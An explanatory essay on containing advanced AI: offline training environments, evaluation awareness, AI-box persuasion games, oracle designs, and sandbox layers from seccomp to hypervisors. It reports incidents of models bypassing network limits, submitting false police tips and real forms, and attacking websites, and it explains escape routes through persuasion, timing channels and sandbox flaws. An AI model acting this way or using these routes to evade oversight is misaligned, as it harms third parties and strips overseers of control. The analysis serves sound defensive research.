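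Each of these could help an AI working against its operators. The operator's name and history would make persuasion easier, and the model number would narrow the search for flaws in the hardware. Even the date and the headlines would help it invent a plausible emergency outside.

Limiting what a model can learn about the outside also makes tests more accurate. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a test's questions unaided and can find the answers to half of them online. If it looks up that half and solves 40% of the rest, it will score 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4), or 70%. The models that broke into Hugging Face reached a database of answers in this way. A smaller case led to OpenAI's September pause. *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (Diario TI, 2026) reports that the model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool found nothing useful,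 so it got around the network restrictions and put its questions to a public chatbot. A correct answer would then have reflected the chatbot's knowledge as well as the model's.

### Ways to keep information out

The simplest method is to give the AI no live data, so that it has only what it learned in training and what the operator types. Before the July break-in, OpenAI did this for only some tasks, by disabling internet access in the sandboxes where models carried out their actions.

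Many tasks need web pages, so a developer can give the AI a stored copy of the web instead of live access. The AI can read these pages, but its requests never reach the sites' owners, and it learns nothing that happened after the date of the copy. The copy will also have gaps. OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a search feature that works from stored pages. On its help page, OpenAI warns that the feature may fail to retrieve a particular address and does not suit work that needs up-to-the-minute information.

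A stored page cannot process an order or save a form, so an AI that has to learn to use websites needs working imitations. Infobae's *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026) describes a closed, artificial internet that Google has built for this purpose. The AI uses a version of the Chrome browser inside an isolated container. When it tries to open YouTube, for example, the system intercepts the request and sends it to an imitation on a local server. The system issues a security certificate on the spot, which the browser accepts because Google has set it up to trust the issuer.

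Three AI subagents build the imitation sites. One decides what a site must do, such as keeping the contents of a shopping cart, and produces simple images. Another writes the code, and the third looks for faults. Google can run thousands of safety tests a day on these sites without risking that an agent deletes somebody's data or buys something by accident. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, also generate artificial computer environments and tasks, because training agents on real systems is hard to scale and creates security risks. Agents trained in these environments did better on unfamiliar tests involving websites, command lines and graphical programs, so practice in an imitation can carry over to other settings.

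An older idea, listed in AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, is to place a virtual world between the AI and the real one, so that any hostile intentions would become apparent there first. This works only if the AI believes the virtual world is real or does not care which world it is in.

The same list includes periodic resets of the AI's memory, which are meant to stop it from accumulating facts about its operators over many runs. Resetting a language model is easy in ordinary use, because its weights do not change while people talk to it, and each conversation starts afresh unless the developer lets notes or files persist. Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting the weights during training, so clearing the text a model has just read does not remove what it learned in earlier episodes. Operators can also undo a reset by pasting an old answer into a new conversation. Some designs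 need memory to work at all. BoMAI learns from the history of all its episodes, and would stay incompetent if somebody erased that history each time.

The remaining method is to filter the training data so that the AI never learns certain things. It limits knowledge that the other methods don't affect, but it is the hardest to carry out.

### OpenAI's offline world

In training, OpenAI has replaced live web access with what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored pages that it has indexed for its most advanced models to search. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that models also work in simulated internet environments. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced the change on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

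Agents in the offline world can still browse, search and use applications, but they cannot reach anything outside it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they have browsers, tools for operating a computer and places to write and run code, and that they may communicate only with agents they are authorised to contact.

OpenAI built this world because it sells agents that use the web. One of its products, Dots, browses and operates apps on a customer's behalf, and a model needs to have seen web pages to do this well. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) summarises the company's reasoning that a connection used to teach a model to browse could also let a capable, misaligned agent affect systems that OpenAI does not control. A stored web removes most of that risk while still teaching the model most of what it would learn from the live one.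 OpenAI says that training and most evaluations do not need the live internet, and that the policy will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would be.

The offline world is for the research stage, and OpenAI gives models wider access once employees and customers begin to use them.

In the September case, the model went outside only after the permitted search had failed, which shows that a gap in the stored web can itself cause a problem. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop did not work, and somebody cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A fuller collection of pages would have given the model less reason to look elsewhere. But no collection can hold everything, so training also has to teach models that it is acceptable to say they could not find an answer.

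### Anthropic's limits on live access

Anthropic reached a similar policy through its evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A misconfigured test environment had connected the models to the internet. In a fourth case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

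In October, Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It covers cases where Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data restricted by a token or a fee, or got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and says they had minimal effect on the world.

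Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic found the submission more than two months later, a delay the department called unacceptable. The article also reports that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

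That last case suggests a practice copy offers little protection if the model can still reach the real site. If the copy breaks on one run in a hundred and the model then uses the live page, ten thousand runs will produce about a hundred real submissions. With no live connection, the same fault would produce about a hundred failed runs.

Anthropic responded by extending its limits on live internet access to all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. It built tools to detect and block unsafe web actions, and in a trial these stopped all the reported cases. This is modest evidence that the tools work, since Anthropic knew about those cases beforehand.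 The company is also removing or repairing training environments that reward a model for working around restrictions, which may matter more in the long run.

### What the questions give away

Armstrong, Bostrom and Anders Sandberg discuss confined question-answering systems in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). They consider limits on input a weak form of control because a very capable system could infer a great deal from the questions people ask it.

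The scope for such inferences can be estimated in bits. Identifying one person among eight billion takes log₂(8 × 10⁹), or about 33 bits. Ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter once its predictability is taken into account, so a 200-letter question carries about 200 bits. Most of them concern the subject of the question, but the spelling, the units, the choice of problem and the gaps in the asker's knowledge all reveal something about the asker. An operator who asks how to cut a data centre's cooling bill before the summer reveals that the data centre exists, that its owner has a budget, and roughly what time of year it is.

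Language models were already good at inferring personal details from ordinary text some years ago. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models the posts of real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual traffic manoeuvre that points to Melbourne. Software that strips personal details from text did not solve the problem, because a phrase like that does not look like a personal detail.

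The objection has a limit, because an AI can infer a fact only if that fact affects something it observes. However intelligent it is, it can't work out a randomly chosen password from questions about cooling, or which guard drew the night shift by lot. Restricting input therefore works best for arbitrary facts, such as keys, network addresses and staff rotas, and worst for general ones, such as how people respond to flattery. A builder can make more facts arbitrary by choosing schedules and codes at random.

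### What training has already supplied

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote before large language models, when one could imagine an AI that started out knowing almost nothing. A model trained on human text already contains information about psychology, locks, computer chips, AI companies and probably AI containment itself when it is placed in the room. Cutting its network connection doesn't remove this knowledge but does stop it from being updated, so the model's knowledge of current events ends around the date of its last training data.

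Developers would have to filter out the knowledge before training. "The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus", the title of a post listed by the AI Alignment Forum, describes an extreme version. An AI trained only on Sumerian texts from ancient Mesopotamia would know nothing about computers. But the surviving texts amount to a few million words, while developers train today's models on trillions, so with current methods the AI would also know very little about anything else.

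Narrower filters do work. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data. The models did badly on questions about the removed subject but about as well as unfiltered models on others. This ignorance withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards could resist. However, the models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

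That experiment is encouraging for a subject with clear boundaries. Knowledge about operators is harder to isolate because almost every novel, email and court report contains some human psychology. Knowledge of computer hardware is easier to separate, but an AI without it would be a poor programmer. If ten million documents in a training set discuss how people test and confine AIs, a filter that catches 99% of them still leaves a hundred thousand, and a capable model may be able to use those to reconstruct what was removed.

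An operator who wants a sealed AI's help with a subject will type in the information the filter removed, so the filter can keep the AI ignorant only of matters that never come up in its work. Filtering is therefore more useful for a narrow system, such as one that only proves theorems, than for a general assistant.

### A test that depends on isolation

One test for consciousness requires keeping the AI ignorant of certain human ideas. The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed this AI Consciousness Test in *Is Anyone Home?* (2017), an article in *Scientific American*. They observe that people easily grasp ideas that depend on having inner experience, such as a mind leaving its body, two people swapping bodies, or life after death. If an AI found these ideas equally natural without having learned them from people, that would be some evidence that it has experiences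 of its own.

The test is a conversation that gets harder as it goes on. The examiner first asks whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts, then brings in stories about swapped bodies and afterlives, and later discusses the philosophy of consciousness. At the hardest level, the examiner checks whether the machine invents an idea of this kind without prompting.

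Schneider and Turner saw that an AI could pass their consciousness test by imitation, so they borrowed boxing from AI safety to prevent it. During the test, the AI would have no internet access and no knowledge about consciousness or neuroscience. It would need to stay boxed only until the test ended, so they were not very worried by the argument that a superintelligent machine would eventually escape.

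Some invented numbers show why the isolation matters so much. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain AI is conscious. In isolation, a conscious AI would talk convincingly about experience half the time, and an unconscious one would do so 1% of the time. If the AI does talk that way, Bayes' rule gives

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

so the examiner should now put the chance at about 85%. If enough human talk about feelings has leaked into the training data for an unconscious AI to pass 20% of the time, the figure drops to 22%. For a model trained on ordinary text, which can discuss the soul fluently whether or not it is conscious, it stays near 10%.

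Today's language models are therefore unsuitable subjects, and it would be very hard to make them suitable with a filter. Language is full of reports of experience, from "it hurts" to "I see what you mean". An AI that had never encountered such phrases might not understand the questions, in which case its failure would show nothing about whether it was conscious. Pittman and Hanks (2020), in *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that containment also puts a barrier between the AI and its examiners, and that someone must decide beforehand which knowledge to withhold without being able to interact freely with it. They also point out that existing work assumes machine consciousness would be similar enough to human consciousness for people to recognise it.

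### Can the AI tell that it is in a test?

Testers usually want to know how a model will behave after release, but the model may notice differences between a closed room and the outside world. Google's engineers built their imitation websites carefully for this reason. Infobae reports that an agent may suspect a test when it finds a static page with dead buttons, and that it sometimes behaves differently as a result.

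Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to say which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real case at random, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary chats, which suggests that simulated websites would be harder to pass off as real. Models have become far more capable since, so 0.83 is probably too low for current ones.

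That study asked the models directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) instead counted how often the model brought up the possibility of a test unprompted, which it did in about 13% of transcripts from an automated behaviour audit. This is a minimum for how often the model noticed, since it can notice a test without mentioning it.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it showed awareness of a test and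 more common if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested.

A simple formula gives the size of the resulting error:

observed rate = a × r + (1 − a) × q

Here a is the chance that the model recognises the test, r is how often it misbehaves when it does, and q is how often it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. If a is 80%, r is zero and q is 5%, the tester sees misbehaviour in 1% of runs, a fifth of the true rate. As a approaches 100%, the test stops providing information about q, however many times the tester repeats it.

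In 2026 the opposite mistake did more visible damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations in which Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the internet. One model published a malicious software package on a public site, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was too willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic has signed an agreement with the evaluation group METR for an independent investigation.

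A model that believes its situation isn't real may behave better than usual if it suspects its character is being tested, but it may also attack targets without restraint if it thinks they are fake. Frequent practice in simulations could make such attacks more likely, because a model that has encountered ten thousand fake shops has good reason to expect the next one to be fake too. Developers could counter this by penalising harmful actions in simulations as if they were real, except where the task explicitly permits them.

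Making the room more realistic helps, but it is very hard to hide that a stored copy of the web stops at a certain date. A model trained on a copy from September will see pages from December soon after its release, and those pages are good evidence that it has left the training environment. An AI that was waiting for such evidence could behave perfectly until then. Developers can refresh the copy or invent later news, but the AI may notice that the invented news is inconsistent. They can also use the closed environment for real work, so that isolation alone no longer reveals a test, but the AI would still notice when the isolation ended. Evidence about its behaviour after that point has to come from outside the room, and OpenAI now monitors its frontier models in most of the settings where employees and customers use them.

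## The people in the room and the answers they carry out

The builders deliberately let the operator carry the AI's answers out of the room, because the answers are useful only if they leave it. An AI could use this channel to persuade somebody to break a rule or release it. Even if everyone follows the rules, it could give an answer that does harm when people act on it. BoMAI has no incentive to do either, but it does have an incentive to influence the operator who scores it.

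### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought they could seal up a superhuman AI and refuse to let it out. He offered to play the AI in a private text chat. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to talk to him for at least two hours and could release him at any point. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers released him. He later played three more games for much larger sums and won only the first.

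After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for anyone who wanted to try it:

- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything real, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and willingly. A gatekeeper who accepts a dangerous blueprint from the AI has not lost.
- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking, and may not consult friends or a committee.
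- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

Justin Corwin ran 26 similar games. According to the AI Alignment Forum, Corwin set no time limit and approached the gatekeepers himself, while Yudkowsky's had come to him. Both men got out in many of their games, but not all. Other players have had mixed results. Tuxedage, who had won a game as the AI, played two more to find out whether he had won by skill or luck, and lost both.

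In a 2002 message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky explained that people kept telling him they could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say that would change their minds, and that he meant the game to prove them wrong. The games are good evidence against that particular claim. A single release is enough, because if a person can talk their way out, a more persuasive AI presumably can too.

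The AI-box games are poor evidence of how often a real guard would give in. Three releases in Yudkowsky's five games would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if his gatekeepers had been a random sample, and they were not. He at first played only against people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, and later against people willing to bet large sums on the game. Tuxedage chose the highest bidders as opponents. Someone who pays hundreds of dollars to play may be unusually stubborn, or unusually keen to see the persuasion work.

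Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret so that doubters could not read them and decide that they would have resisted. But the secrecy makes the releases hard to interpret, because nobody can check whether he won with an argument that would persuade a real guard or with one that works only in a game, such as the claim that a release would make the public take AI risk more seriously. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

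The stakes were unrealistic in Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which he played the AI. A gatekeeper could release him without harming anyone, and he had nothing real to offer in return. Armstrong argues in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a guard's genuine altruism is no defence, because a very capable AI can offer a world without hunger or disease and may be able to deliver it.

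### How persuasive current models are

Controlled studies now give much better evidence about persuasion, though mostly about changing opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

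The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral subject did. It beat elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had picked the topics and researched them in advance. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, where people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers raised it by 7.

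The most useful finding for containment is that the AI lost its advantage over debaters when the researchers held it to roughly their length and pace. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, whereas debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. With them, it still persuaded people, but no better than debaters who had since had extra coaching. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. A slow screen with a word limit would therefore be a cheap way to protect operators, at least against models like these.

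Other studies have reached different results on whether an AI is more persuasive when it has information about its target. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such details. If the human had an even chance, GPT-4's would be 64.4%. This would be a good reason to keep the operator's name and history from the AI. But a smaller experiment by Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, reported in *LLM Wardens* (2026), found no reliable benefit from giving a model its target's personality scores.

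That experiment comes closer to a guard's situation because it measured decisions. The 120 participants each worked through four tasks with an AI assistant, such as hiring someone or setting up a coding agent. In some tasks the assistant had a hidden goal, which in the coding agent task was to get access to the user's whole home directory. When there was a hidden goal, participants made the decision that served it 65.4% of the time, though some might have made the same choice unprompted. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) also reported that manipulative agents swayed financial and emotional decisions in a randomised trial with 233 people, and that the agents did not need sophisticated psychological tactics.

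### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

A guard could agree with the AI 13 points more than before and still keep the door shut. Opening it would break a rule the guard had accepted in advance and put a job and possibly many lives at risk. The participants in these studies had no such rule to keep and little to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell their participants whether they were talking to a machine, and acknowledge that persuasion may work differently when the stakes are higher. A trained guard who knows that the AI may be manipulative should be much harder to persuade.

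However, an operator may talk to the AI for months, and the AI needs to persuade them only once. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads an operator to break a serious rule. If twenty operators each have one conversation a day for 250 working days, they will hold 5,000 conversations, and the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%.

A person may also breach containment without being asked to. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer testing the company's chatbot LaMDA, became convinced that it was sentient. He shared confidential information about it publicly and invited a lawyer to represent it, and Google dismissed him. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models and probably had no plan. Lemoine acted out of concern for it, a motive that a rule against bribery or threats would not cover.

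### Counting answers in bits

One way to protect operators is to let the AI say very little. A reply chosen from N options can carry at most log₂ N bits. Armstrong suggests allowing only "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per answer, so a hundred answers carry at most about 158 bits. The number of options sets the limit because typed answers arrive without the noise that limits a stray radio signal.

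A 500-word page has about 2,500 letters and, at roughly one bit per letter, carries about 2,500 bits. An AI would need nearly 1,600 three-way answers to convey as much. At twenty questions a day, this would take eleven weeks, and the AI would also have to get the operator to read the answers as a code. Flattery, threats and promises all take words, so a limit this strict makes them very slow.

The limit holds only if the AI cannot add options of its own. If it can choose which second of a minute to answer in, the timing carries up to log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits, more than three times as much as the answer itself. Not replying is a fourth option. The software should therefore release every answer at a fixed moment and show "undetermined" if none has arrived.

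More detailed answers are more useful, but they also carry more information out of the room. If operators ask for a probability to three figures, there are about a thousand possible replies, so each reply carries about 10 bits. Armstrong points out that the extra detail may still be justified, because operators will need fewer follow-up questions.

Limiting the number of bits an AI can send does not make any single answer safe to act on. If a health ministry asks whether a new vaccine is safe for ten million people, the AI can falsely answer "yes" in less than two bits. The number of bits measures how many alternatives the AI can choose between, but the people who ask the question decide how much depends on the choice.

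A series of small answers can also add up to a large decision. If engineers settle a design by asking an AI 30 questions with three possible answers each, the AI is choosing among 3³⁰ possible designs, or about 200 trillion. It doesn't have to persuade anyone, because the engineers are using its answers as they intended. Armstrong warns that an AI could steer human development in this way.

### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read it

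In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) tried to remove an AI oracle's reason to manipulate its readers while still rewarding it for good answers. They assumed, pessimistically, that at least one message the oracle could write would lead people to release it, that the oracle would find that message, and that it would prefer release to any other reward.

Their first design, the counterfactual oracle, relies on occasionally hiding an answer. Each time the oracle answers, a random process decides whether to erase the answer, perhaps with a chance of 1%. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true result and scores the answer against it. The reward is

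R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if it is not, F is the quantity in question, such as a share price in three months' time, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a proper scoring rule, a score whose average is highest when the forecaster gives its honest expectation. A simple example is S = −(F − o)². The average squared error equals the variance of F, which the oracle cannot change, plus the squared gap between o and the expected value of F. The oracle does best by closing that gap.

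The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. If people do read it, the oracle has already received a reward of zero, so a message designed to win its release now earns nothing. The oracle's best policy is to predict what will happen if the answer stays hidden.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Forecasts that people saw were partly self-fulfilling. The actual profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise earn 6, publishing a forecast of 6 produces a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could do better by forecasting 10.5, which would produce a profit of 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6, and its error fell to zero on erased answers but not on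 published ones.

This design suits questions about things a machine can measure later, such as prices, profits or the number of cases in an epidemic. It also suits warnings, because people want to know what will happen if nobody acts so that they can prevent it. Answers can be any length. But the oracle cannot give a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works unless somebody tests it after an erasure, so that the automatic system has a result to score.

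The oracle also needs many questions to learn, because it learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. When an answer is erased, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which they had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, so nobody has to throw away a real answer.

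The safety argument assumes that the oracle cares only about this reward and cannot tamper with the automatic scorer. If either assumption fails, allowing long answers gives the oracle plenty of opportunity to manipulate its readers.

### An oracle that chooses from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle can pick only from a list of answers that people have drawn up and consider safe to read. People see the answer before the oracle gets its reward, and they may act on it. The oracle might still prefer to be released, but no answer on the list would get it released.

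Suppose the list contains five companies, and investors want to know which share will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the reward

R = (n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the chosen company's place in the final ranking. The oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it comes last. It must care only about the current question. An oracle that also counted later rewards could give a series of answers that were harmless one at a time and dangerous together.

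People who see the answer can act on it and change the result. If investors buy whatever the oracle names, it may pick the share that its recommendation would lift the most. The design therefore works best when publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

The low-bandwidth oracle can handle questions that no automatic system could score. A foundation choosing among many research projects could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is entirely subjective. A counterfactual oracle could not easily do this, because a machine has to score its answer while the answer stays hidden.

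Splitting a long answer between several oracles can undo the protection of a limit on message length. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. This is fine if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the rest. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when somebody reads it and lets them out.

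Both designs deal with the oracle's release, but they don't guarantee that its advice is good. A list of five companies may be safe to read and still include one that ruins the investor.

### Protecting the staff

In the AI-box games, the person who talked to the AI also had the power to release it. A real project can split these roles between operators, who talk to the AI but cannot release it, and gatekeepers, who can release it but never talk to it. The AI then has to persuade an operator who goes on to persuade a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers can make that harder by ignoring personal appeals and deciding only on dates fixed in advance, using test results on a standard form. The drawback is that they know less about the system they are judging.

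The number of gatekeepers matters less than the voting rule. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, independently of the others, its chance of release is 27% when any one of them can release it, 2.8% when a majority must agree, and 0.1% when all three must agree. Requiring agreement helps less if the gatekeepers do not judge independently. Yudkowsky suggested games against a committee but left them for others to run.

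Delay is another protection that the games ruled out. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a losing player's account, pointed out that a sensible guard would respond to a plausible argument by thinking about it overnight and consulting other people. A rule against granting new access on the day of the request would build in that delay. It would also make an invented emergency much less effective, but it would slow the response to a real one.

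Rotating operators limits how long the AI can work on one person, and there is some evidence that breaks help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, though they have not tested the effect of repeated conversations. Rotation also exposes more people to the AI. If one person in a thousand would give in, a team of five has a 0.5% chance of including such a person, and a team of a hundred has a 9.5% chance. A small pool of operators who take regular breaks is therefore better than a steady supply of new ones.

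A second AI can watch the conversation for the operator. Wachowiak and colleagues gave some participants a "warden", a weaker model that read the chat and privately warned them of manipulation. The success rate of assistants with hidden goals fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warden also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 percentage points. Because the warden could only advise and nearly a third of attempts still worked, it is better as an addition to the other rules than as a replacement. A very capable AI might also learn to write messages that the warden misreads.

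### Checking answers before anyone uses them

Staff rules do little about a harmful answer that everyone accepts in good faith, so somebody other than the operator has to check the answers. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, then choosing some of the answers at random and testing them exhaustively. The testers have to choose after the AI has answered, so that the AI cannot behave well only on the answers it expects them to test.

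If the checkers test 1,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong. This tests general reliability well but would probably miss a rare, deliberate lie. If the AI gives 100,000 answers and lies in only one, the sample has a 1% chance of including it. Important answers therefore need to be checked individually, even if earlier checks found no errors.

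Armstrong also proposes putting the same question to several AIs that cannot communicate. A lie goes undetected only if they all tell the same one. The method works badly with very short answers. If the truth is "yes" and there are only two wrong replies, two AIs that each chose a lie at random would agree half the time. With a thousand possible replies, they would agree about one time in a thousand. A tight limit on output therefore slows manipulation but makes two false answers more likely to match.

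The safest questions have answers that are hard to find and easy to check. If an operator asks for the prime factors of a large number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together and using ordinary software to confirm that each is prime. If the AI must also list them from smallest to largest, only one reply is correct, so the AI cannot hide a message in its wording. Most questions people would want to ask a very capable AI are not like this. A new drug, for example, can have many acceptable designs, and the final check requires testing it on people.

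## Physical isolation compared with software sandboxes

Sealed rooms are rare in AI development. Companies train and test their models in ordinary data centres, often on machines that many projects share, and rely on software to isolate a model's programs from the rest of the computer and the internet. Software barriers cost much less than sealed rooms and let thousands of people work from their own desks. However, they have to work correctly at far more points, and the newest models are very good at finding flaws in them.

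### The layers, from the inside out

A language model only produces text. It acts when a program around it carries out the commands it writes, so a sandbox has to restrict that program. Developers usually put several barriers around the program, and each barrier depends on a different part of the system working correctly.

The innermost barrier is the programming language. Babcock and colleagues explain that a program with no networking functions should in principle be unable to open a network connection, even if a clever AI is running inside it. This protection depends on the security of the language and every library the program uses. Many machine-learning libraries contain parts written in C++, where common mistakes in handling memory can let an attacker run their own code. Safer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. But a program in any language still depends on the hardware,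 and researchers have shown that certain computations can cause a fault that corrupts the computer's memory.

The next barrier restricts what a process, or running program, can request from the kernel, the core of the operating system. A process needs the kernel to open a file or send data, for example, and Linux offers more than 300 kinds of request. Before the risky code starts, the developer can set the kernel to block most of them. The strictest mode of Linux's seccomp feature allows only four, which let a process read and write files that are already open and then stop. This barrier depends on the kernel to block the rest, and on whoever chose the permitted requests to have chosen safely.

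A software container gives a group of processes its own view of the files, the network and the other programs on the machine. From inside, it looks like a separate computer. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a single kernel flaw can expose all of them. A container's isolation also depends on its settings, and a hurried engineer may give the container more privileges than its job needs.

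A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program that takes over that kernel still controls only a simulated computer. The isolation depends on the hypervisor, the software that divides the real processor, memory and devices among the virtual machines. Hypervisors can be fairly small, which leaves fewer places for mistakes and less code to review. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, whereas Firecracker, which Amazon wrote to run lightweight virtual machines in its cloud, has about 50,000, although it also relies on part of the Linux kernel.

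The hypervisor's security in turn depends on the processor, the devices and their firmware. Babcock and colleagues worried most about graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, because their firmware was very complex and they shared memory with the host computer but lacked the protections of ordinary processors. Chip makers have since added some of those protections, but the software that drives a GPU is still large and still needs deep access to the machine. A developer who doesn't trust the hardware's barriers can use an emulator, which imitates every instruction in software. Malware analysts do this, but it can make a program run several times slower.

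The outermost software layer is the network perimeter, a set of firewalls and cloud settings that control which machines may send what, and where. It runs on separate equipment, so it can still work even if every layer inside it has failed. It depends on its settings being correct and on every permitted destination being trustworthy. Like an air gap, a perimeter stands between the cluster and the internet, but it leaves the cable connected and uses rules to limit what passes along it.

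An attacker normally has to break the inner layers before reaching the outer ones. In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues therefore advise combining barriers from different categories, so that no single flaw defeats them all. In an earlier paper, they also note that programs outside the sandbox open the AI's answers and logs, which leave it legitimately. An image that exploits a flaw in the program displaying it would give the AI a foothold outside all the layers. Babcock and colleagues consider such routes more important to defend than ordinary ones because one exploit can bypass several barriers.

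Large clusters are harder to sandbox because a big model runs on many machines that must exchange data constantly, while most sandboxing tools were designed for one machine. Babcock and colleagues expected every machine to need a trusted enforcer with high privileges alongside the untrusted AI process. In practice, engineers copy the same settings to every machine, so the settings tend to be correct on all of them or wrong on all of them. If errors were instead independent, with a one in 10,000 chance on each machine, a cluster of 10,000 machines would have a 63% chance of at least one wrong setting.

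### Six requirements for a container

Babcock and colleagues use "container" more broadly, for everything that lets researchers test an AI safely and trust the results. They set six requirements:

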